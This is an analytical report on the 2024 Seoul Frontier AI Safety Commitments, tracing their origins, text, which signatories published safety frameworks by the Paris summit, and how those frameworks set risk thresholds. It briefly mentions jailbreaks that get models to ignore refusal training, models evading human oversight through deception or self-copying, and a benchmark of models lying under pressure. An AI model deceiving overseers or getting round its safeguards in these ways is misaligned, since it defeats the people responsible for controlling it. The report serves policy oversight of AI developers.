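# The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul Summit and Whether Companies Kept Them

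## What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework had to state the point at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

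The Commitments are neither a law nor a treaty, and the two governments that secured and announced them took no power to enforce them. This matched British policy at the time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government set up an AI Safety Institute and brought other countries together on AI risk, but did not regulate the development of frontier models.

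### Where the idea came from

The Commitments draw on three earlier efforts, all from the second half of 2023. In July 2023, the White House announced promises from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It contains eight promises, including security testing before release, public reports on what a system can and cannot do, and protection of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. None addresses a level of risk at which a company would stop.

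In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into "AI safety levels" and required stricter security and safeguards at each higher level (Anthropic, 2023). A level 3 model, for example, would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to secure the weights of such a model against theft by non-state attackers before training it, and to have experts test it intensively before deploying it. The company would pause training or delay release if it could not yet meet these conditions. The policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

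Anthropic credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and later took the name METR. A week after Anthropic's policy came out, the non-profit wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a good policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, a response when a model passes the limits, and accountability. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

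The British government then took up the idea ahead of its own summit at Bletchley Park in November. Six companies published their safety policies at its request on 27 October 2023, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government issued a guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Its section on "responsible capability scaling" described most of what sixteen companies would agree to in Seoul seven months later: risk thresholds set in advance, specific safeguards tied to each threshold, and preparations to pause. Companies could choose which of the guide's practices to adopt, and the government stressed that it was not mandating any combination.

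### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise of the following form: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place, and it will delay if they are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons. With one step added from the British guide, it runs like this:

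1. The developer sets a threshold. In the example, a model crosses it once it can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
2. The developer tests its models, during training as well as before release, to see how close they are to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. It deploys the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user who wants the dangerous advice, and it stores the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get at them.
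4. The developer assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. The British guide includes this step because mitigations chosen in advance may turn out to be too weak.
5. If the developer cannot put adequate mitigations in place, it does not deploy the model or even store it. In practice this means pausing development when tests give early warning.

Such a promise appeals partly because people can support it without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the protections soon, while those who think such models are decades away can regard the promise as a commitment to run some tests.

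The weak point is measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would ask novices to build a real weapon with a model's help and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers therefore rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well has not necessarily crossed it. The Carnegie Endowment suggests leaving a buffer by applying the protections once a model is close to the threshold.

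Mitigations can fail. Users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to ignore its training to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can undo that training altogether. This matters for the Commitments because some signatories publish their weights. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body, both reaffirmed their open releases in their statements welcoming the Seoul text.

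Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of this general kind when they signed, but some were stricter than others. OpenAI's framework barred the company from deploying any model that still scored above "medium" risk after mitigation, and from further developing any that still scored above "high". Google DeepMind's framework let the company choose mitigations case by case. If the mitigations for a model were not ready in time, the company would put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols".

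### The signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original sixteen companies. Nine were American, according to the list of home countries in Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added four more, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

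| Home country | Agreed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The update log on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had no later entry as of June 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had driven down Nvidia's share price in the weeks before the Paris summit, is not on the list. Some signatories train models at the leading edge, while Nvidia mainly designs chips and Samsung mainly makes electronics, so how much of the text applies varies by company.

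### The text, paragraph by paragraph

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which has an opening statement, eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes", and a few definitions in footnotes.

Two of the firmest promises are in the opening statement, outside the numbered paragraphs. The companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. They also say their approaches may change as the science develops, and promise to explain any such changes and the reasons for them in public updates. In the rest of the statement, they reaffirm existing good practices, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content. These practices largely repeat the promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

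Paragraphs I to V come under the first outcome, which concerns the identification and management of risk.

Under paragraph I, companies commit to assessing the risks of their models across the whole life cycle. They must assess a model before deploying it. They must also assess it before or during training, and consider the results of outside evaluators, but only "as appropriate".

Under Paragraph II, companies will set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will monitor how close their models come to them. The rest of the paragraph uses the weaker "should". Thresholds should take account of input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and should fit the international agreements those governments have joined. Companies should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations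 in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

In Paragraph III, the companies promised to describe how they would find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

Paragraph IV contains the halt clause. Companies first promise to set out explicit processes for handling a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold, including a rule that they continue "only if they assess" that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. In the next sentence, which made the headlines, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

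The halt clause has no "as appropriate" in it and is, on its face, the strictest sentence in the document, but its force depends on the paragraphs before it. Each company sets its own thresholds under paragraph II, so a company that sets them high will rarely reach them. The company also judges whether a risk exceeds those thresholds. It can hardly refuse to develop a dangerous model unless it checks for the danger during training, and paragraph I makes that check discretionary.

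In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in the work covered by the earlier paragraphs and to take account of emerging best practice, standards and science. This promise is too general to judge as kept or broken.

Paragraph VI, the only one under the second outcome, commits companies to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to doing so. A company that published an excellent framework by the Paris deadline and then ignored it would therefore be in breach.

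The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. A company could therefore satisfy paragraph VIII by stating that no outsider is involved.

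The text also defines three terms. "Frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commitments apply only to these. Because this standard moves as the field advances, a company behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models and therefore few obligations. A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. A company may define "thresholds" by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

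### A checklist for the promise

To judge whether a company kept its commitments, a reader can reduce the text to eight items. Some can be checked using only the company's framework and the relevant dates, while others depend on the company's own assessment.

| What the company promised | Source in the text | What an outsider can check | What rests with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework by the Paris summit | Opening statement | Whether the document exists, and its date | Whether it counts its models as frontier AI |
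| Thresholds that people can test | II and footnote | Whether the wording is specific enough to apply to a real model | Where the line lies, and how far governments had a say |
| Reasons and examples for the thresholds | II | Whether the framework contains them | How much detail to give |
| A process for a breach | IV | Whether the framework sets out steps | The finding that residual risk is acceptable |
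| A halt clause | IV | Whether the framework covers both development and deployment | The finding that mitigations cannot work |
| Public reporting | VII | Which reports the company publishes, and when | What it withholds as risky or commercially sensitive |
| An account of outside involvement | VIII | Whether the company describes any | Whether to involve anyone |
| Reasons for any change of approach | Opening statement | Whether a public explanation accompanies each new version | How candid the explanation is |

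The 2023 British guide is stricter about thresholds than the Seoul text. It recommends observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. A threshold such as "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks" would fail that test unless the company also specified what it would measure and what result would meet the threshold.

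The halt clause is the hardest item to check. It applies only once a model's risks come near a threshold, and most of the evidence at that point is the company's own test results. A company that never reports a breach may have safe models, lenient thresholds or weak tests, and outsiders cannot tell which without details that paragraph VII allows the company to withhold.

### What the text leaves out

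The Commitments have no enforcement mechanism. They name no body to receive or judge companies' frameworks, no penalty for failing to publish one, and no deadline after the Paris summit. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight and did not cover competitors that had not joined.

The Commitments also do not define "severe risk", and Tech Monitor noted that the signatories did not agree on a shared, precise threshold. Two companies could therefore both comply while tolerating very different dangers. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that their examples included a model that helps non-state actors acquire chemical or biological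 weapons and one that evades human oversight through deception or by copying itself. China did not sign the ministers' statement, although a Chinese company had signed the Commitments.

The Seoul commitments do not explicitly mention models that a company uses only internally. The British guide had warned of harm "during internal deployment", and METR had argued that a developer unable to prevent misuse should not deploy a model even to its own staff. The Seoul text refers to development and deployment without defining either word. "Deploy" could include internal use, but if it does not, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before the required assessment was due.

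The promise is stricter because the Commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals are pressing ahead dangerously. In its 2023 account, METR had suggested that such a company might continue as well if it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. A signatory that relaxes its limits because a competitor has done so can cite the clause about evolving approaches, which requires it to give public reasons, but paragraph IV does not make the halt depend on what others do.

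### Reactions in May 2024

The government's press release included more than twenty statements welcoming the Commitments. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it was a world first for so many companies from so many places to accept the same commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, called the Commitments a "crucial and historic step forward" and expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, was glad to see companies agree to set red lines.

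Several supporters regarded the text as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the Commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for thresholds that would work across companies, which the text does not provide. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, listed misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, whereas ministers a day later named weapons and loss of control.

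Critics objected mainly that the commitments were voluntary. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Guardian that it was problematic for companies to decide both what is dangerous and what to do about it. Her colleague Matt Davies compared AI with medicines in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. Drug companies have some input into safety testing, he said, but a regulator that can keep products off the market sets the terms. Under a voluntary system, he argued, companies hold all the leverage because they can walk away. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data called self-regulation a classic way for powerful industries to avoid binding rules. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop was also unimpressed by the promises, noting that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks, but he did not favour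 legislation. He trusted politicians even less than the companies, and wanted companies to show concrete cases in which they had held back.

There was already some evidence of whether companies keep such promises. Four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide that access. A spokesperson for the British technology ministry told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

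The companies' frameworks were due at the French summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that French officials told the center safety would be only one of five topics there.

People who already followed these policies closely raised a more practical doubt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks, but hardly anyone seemed to check their contents or whether the companies were following them. Public discussion tended to stop at the fact that these three had safety plans and the others did not. If that continued, a company could publish a nearly empty framework without anyone noticing.

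## Who published a safety framework by the Paris summit

Ten of the first sixteen signatories had a safety framework online when the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025. This count includes a draft from xAI and excludes documents from IBM and Samsung that cover different topics. Of the four companies that joined on 7 February, Magic and Nvidia had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve of twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists these twelve as of March 2025, and an updated edition that December lists the same twelve.

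The table covers all twenty signatories. An asterisk marks those that joined in February 2025.

| Signatory | Document | First published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | Days before Seoul |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Between the two summits |
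| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | Between the two summits, before it joined |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Last days before Paris |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Last days before Paris |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Early February 2025 | Last days before Paris |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Early February 2025 | Last days before Paris |
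| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 or 10 February 2025 | Eve or opening day of the summit |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | Disputed: during the summit or after it |
| Nvidia* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Around the summit or soon after |
| IBM | Statement on existing governance | 7 February 2025 | Last days before Paris; disputed as a framework |
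| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework (on-device AI) | February 2025 | Around the summit; disputed as a framework |
| 01.AI* | None | | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
| MiniMax* | None | | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
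| Zhipu AI | None found; the company says it has one | | Disputed |

### What the deadline achieved

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when they signed the Commitments, so any companies that wrote one because of the Commitments would have to be among the other thirteen original signatories. Seven of those thirteen had published by the Paris summit, if xAI's draft counts, and six had not.

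Naver was the only one of the seven to publish well before the summit. The other six published their documents in February 2025, most of them in the week before it. The file name of Amazon's document contains the dates 7 and 9 February, which suggests that staff were still finishing the text the day before the summit opened. Google DeepMind published a second version of its framework in the same week that Meta published its first.

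This bunching is fairly good evidence that the promise had an effect. Some of these companies might have published a framework eventually, but six of them probably would not have done so within about two weeks without a shared deadline. The effect also ended with the deadline, as METR added no companies to its list between March and December 2025, not even signatories that had missed it.

Publication also varied by home country. Nine of the eleven American signatories are among METR's twelve, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Naver, G42 and Cohere). Home governments do not seem to explain the whole difference, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both from the United Arab Emirates and only G42 published.

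### xAI's draft

METR's March 2025 list includes xAI's document but marks it as a draft. The file name of the copy METR linked to includes the date 20 February 2025, nine days after the summit closed. xAI appears to have posted an earlier version on 10 February, the day the summit opened. It also appears to have given itself three months to finish the policy, and it missed that deadline.

xAI's draft can reasonably be counted because it was public, covered both malicious use and loss of control, and proposed numerical thresholds, which most other frameworks lacked. But the Commitments required each company to publish a framework it would follow, and xAI's text described procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. Outsiders could read this as a statement of what xAI was considering, but they could not hold the company to it.

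By December 2025, METR had dropped the word "draft" from its entry for xAI, so xAI belongs in any count made at the end of that year. Whether it met the deadline depends on whether a draft was enough and whether a version from the opening day of the Paris summit was in time. The official wording does not settle the second point. The Commitments set the deadline at the summit, while the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued at the close of the Seoul meeting, put it "ahead of" the summit.

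### IBM and Samsung

IBM responded to the deadline on 7 February 2025 with a web page, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). Its subtitle refers to an "AI Safety and Governance Framework", and IBM says its practices align with the core objectives of the Seoul text. Most of the page describes things IBM already had: its principles for trust and transparency, its ethics governance, and a guide to using its Granite models, published the previous October. The guide takes developers through data preparation, training, evaluation and feedback.

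IBM's page contains no threshold for severe risk and no account of what IBM would do if a model's risks proved too great. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a register of published policies, therefore treats the page as a summary of existing governance practices and does not list it as a framework. This seems right, since the opening statement of the Commitments asks for a framework "focused on severe risks". IBM could have argued that its Granite models are not frontier models and that the promise hardly applied to it, but it did not do so on the page.

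Samsung published a five-page *AI Safety Framework* about AI that runs on consumer devices such as phones. It covers user privacy, reliability and malicious attacks. These are sensible concerns for an electronics maker, but a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks that the ministers in Seoul had in mind.

Samsung's *AI Ethics* says the company fulfilled its commitments in February 2025, when it took part in the Paris summit and announced the framework. However, it is referring to the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", a separate set of promises from the same week in May 2024. Samsung may have kept that pledge in full, but this does not show that it kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government lists it as having joined.

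### The companies that joined late

The Commitments set no separate deadline for companies that joined later. Read literally, they gave the four late joiners a weekend to publish a safety framework. Most readers would allow them longer, but any reasonable extension had run out ten months later. By then Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

Magic, a Californian company that builds coding models, had published its AGI Readiness Policy months before it joined the commitments. The policy covers models that Magic had not yet built, and commits the company to detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it deploys a frontier coding model.

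*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the current version of Nvidia's document, states that the company has no frontier models under development. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models in existence, so no existing model can qualify. The Commitments also include models that match those abilities.

The document still sets out a procedure. Nvidia scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score decides the category. A frontier model would fall into category 5, where an independent body such as the company's AI ethics committee has to approve a detailed risk assessment. The hazards on Nvidia's list include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This is more than IBM offered, and METR counts it. METR counted an earlier version in March 2025; the one now online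 applies from August 2025.

Magic and Nvidia had no frontier models, but both wrote policies for models they might build in future. This also weakens the excuse that a signatory without a frontier model has nothing to write about.

### How the count changes

Any count of the companies that published a framework depends on the date used, which companies are included, and what counts as a framework. The next table shows how each choice affects the count.

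| Date | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | First sixteen | Published frameworks | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| End of December 2024 | First sixteen | Published frameworks | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 11 February 2025 | First sixteen | Finished frameworks only | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| 11 February 2025 | First sixteen | xAI's draft as well | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| End of February 2025 | First sixteen | xAI, IBM and Samsung as well | 12 of 16 (75%) |
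| December 2025 | All twenty | METR's list | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| December 2025 | All twenty | METR's list plus IBM and Samsung | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| December 2025 | All twenty | Only frameworks in which METR found capability thresholds | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The share of companies that had published a framework depends mostly on the cutoff date. Among the original sixteen companies, it rose from 25% at the end of December 2024 to 63% by the close of the summit, with the definition changed only to allow a draft. Including the four companies that joined later lowers the 63% to 60%, because two of them published and two did not.

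The number of companies that published a framework could be higher or lower depending on the definition. Counting any document that a company put forward in response to Seoul gives 14 of 20. A stricter count could require capability thresholds, which METR did not find in the documents from Naver, Cohere or Nvidia. Excluding those three, the stricter count is nine.

Cohere is a borderline case. Its framework concentrates on risks to the businesses that buy its models, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory results. METR counts Cohere among the twelve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes it in its table of company frameworks. But METR leaves out IBM, whose document has a similar emphasis on ordinary business risks. Someone who disagrees with IBM's exclusion could fairly argue that METR was too lenient with Cohere.

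Only four of the sixteen companies had published a safety framework by December 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver. The figure of twelve in circulation is wrong. Magic had a policy by then but had not joined the Commitments. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025.

The mistake probably comes from misreading METR's summary, which mentions the sixteen companies that joined in May 2024, then the four that joined later, and then the twelve that had published frameworks. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean twelve of the sixteen. METR's updated edition dates from December 2025, so getting the year wrong by one would explain the rest of the claim. Twelve of sixteen is correct for the end of February 2025 only if IBM and Samsung count, and METR counts neither.

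The Midas Project, a watchdog group that grades the signatories, announced on 19 February 2025 that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). Ten companies had also published a framework, but they were not the same ten. Meta and xAI were in both groups, because they had published frameworks and the Midas Project still judged that they had fallen short.

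### What happened in Paris

The French organisers made very little use of the deadline. Officials had warned the year before that safety would be only one of five topics, and it received less attention than that suggests. The official programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Campos works at SaferAI, which rates companies' frameworks, so he had a professional interest in more scrutiny.

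In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gives much the same account. He writes that companies did present their frameworks in Paris, but in hotels around the city, at sessions the participants had hastily arranged themselves. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. On the second day, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

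So the deadline passed without any official session where companies had to present their frameworks or explain why they had none. This was particularly awkward for France, because its only signatory, Mistral AI, was among the companies that had not published one.

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, explained in a letter to a fellow peer that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. This objection concerned the declaration's text and did nothing to get the missing safety frameworks published.

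In July 2025, members of parliament asked the British government about the commitments, including how ministers would help ensure that all the signatories honoured them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page that republishes parliamentary records, includes the reply from Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was in discussion with all major developers about putting their frameworks into practice.

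Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) shows that Clark had used the same sentence five days earlier in reply to a question about Google, and had welcomed the latest version of Google's framework. Clark did not name a company without a framework, set a new date or mention any consequence in either answer. Both answers came five months after the deadline, when the six companies at the bottom of the first table were still missing from METR's list.

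### The three Chinese signatories

None of the Chinese signatories has a framework on METR's list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds no published framework from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI. It counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish, including companies outside China such as IBM and Samsung.

Zhipu has implied that it did publish a framework. In a 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies that had signed the Commitments about the status of their frameworks. Zhipu answered that its framework was published and that implementation was in progress, though it could have answered that it had not published one yet. That November, a comparison table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) repeated this status under the company's new name, Z.ai.

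These accounts conflict, and the evidence favours METR's. A company can link to a framework it has published, and no public Zhipu document has been found that would settle the question. The questionnaire also let each company decide what "published" meant. xAI gave the same answer as Zhipu in July 2025, when it had published only its draft.

Zhipu may still have an internal policy. It told the institute that it had a written rule to notify a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such rule. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, its rule is a real safety measure, but it does not meet the promise to publish a framework.

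One of Zhipu's answers to the questionnaire is the closest any of the absent companies came to explaining its absence. Asked whether it had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable, Zhipu replied that its models had not reached that level and that it preferred not to release such plans. Although the question was about a different document, the reply suggests that Zhipu sees little reason to publish plans for dangers it does not think it has reached.

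Chinese companies also had a domestic alternative, the China AI Industry Alliance's own safety commitments. Zhipu and 01.AI were among the first to sign them, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these commitments closely resembled the Seoul text and hoped that the Paris summit might bring the two closer together. The similarities it listed were red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for security. A company could do all of this without publishing a threshold. Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul text a few weeks later, but neither had published a framework.

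### The absent companies in 2026

As of December 2026, Mistral and Zhipu have no known public framework. The latest firm evidence on 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute is METR's December 2025 edition, which includes none of them. Their status in 2026 is less certain because any of the four could have published a framework since then without attracting much notice. Neither Mistral nor any of these four is known to have publicly explained the lack of a framework.

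New laws may by now have achieved some of what the Commitments did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Developers of models that pose systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

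Mistral and IBM have signed the European code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. If Mistral has a model covered by the rules on systemic risk, officials in Brussels may hold a Mistral framework that the public has never seen. Mistral would then be meeting its legal duty but still breaking its Seoul promise, because the Commitments required publication.

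California's SB 53 does require publication, but only from companies that qualify as large frontier developers. Inflection AI, the only American company among the six, would have to publish under the law only if it qualified. The Commitments, which Inflection signed in 2024, have no size threshold.

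## Whether the frameworks say which risks are intolerable

Most of the published frameworks describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they are much less clear about how much risk the company will accept once those safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all set thresholds of some kind, but none gives a probability of catastrophe above which it would consider the risk intolerable.

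The Commitments allow thresholds without probabilities, provided it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Many of the companies' definitions depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which careful readers could apply differently.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, xAI's from December 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026. METR quoted the other five companies' frameworks in December 2025, and those companies may have revised them since.

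### Four kinds of threshold

**Capability thresholds** are defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body to which several signatories belong, gives the example of providing clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common kind, mainly because developers can test for such abilities before release. Their drawback is that developers can't infer much from a model's abilities about how people will use it after release.

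**Outcome thresholds** are defined by the harm a model could help cause. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to each, and assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. This approach keeps the focus on harm and suits abilities that are useful to both honest researchers and attackers, but it requires the company to judge every step from the model to the outcome.

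**Risk thresholds** limit the likelihood of a harm of a given size. Under the general form in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries already use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

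A company that sets such a limit in advance will find it harder to rationalize whatever risk its tests later show. But to apply the limit, the company must estimate the risk, and estimates of AI risk are very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

**Benchmark thresholds** set a limit for a model's score on a particular test. xAI (2025) has two. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. They should also be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Benchmark thresholds are the easiest to apply because they only require comparing a score with the limit.

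It is harder to say what xAI's scores mean for safety. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each restricted question, someone who asked twenty would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, and the score does not measure how dangerous that answer is. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would also pass. xAI does not explain why it chose either threshold, and outsiders cannot rerun the biology test because it is internal. xAI also allows itself to deploy a model whose expected benefits outweigh the risk that a benchmark shows.

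Some laws use a fifth measure, the amount of computing power it took to train a model. The Frontier Model Forum and Koessler and colleagues agree that this is useful only as a first filter, because a model's size does not determine how dangerous it is.

### Biological and chemical weapons

All eight companies cover biological weapons, so their wording is easiest to compare on that risk. The table shows one threshold from each framework. Where a company has several levels, the table shows the one that most closely describes helping a non-expert make a known weapon.

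| Company | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated for this threshold |
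| Google DeepMind (first level) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta (first outcome) | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Whatever else would enable the same scenario |
| Microsoft ("High") | People with a medium level of skill, such as a technical education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | Publicly available information, at the lowest level |
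| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Publicly available research and tools |
| xAI | Any user | Get answers to 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | Nothing |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | Not stated |

The comparison in the last column can change whether a model crosses the threshold. As public models and online information improve, each new model adds less to what a person could already find. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by comparing against a fixed point in the past or a world without the technology. Under Meta's wording, a model could stay below the threshold because other tools already offered the same help, even if all of them together had made an attack much easier.

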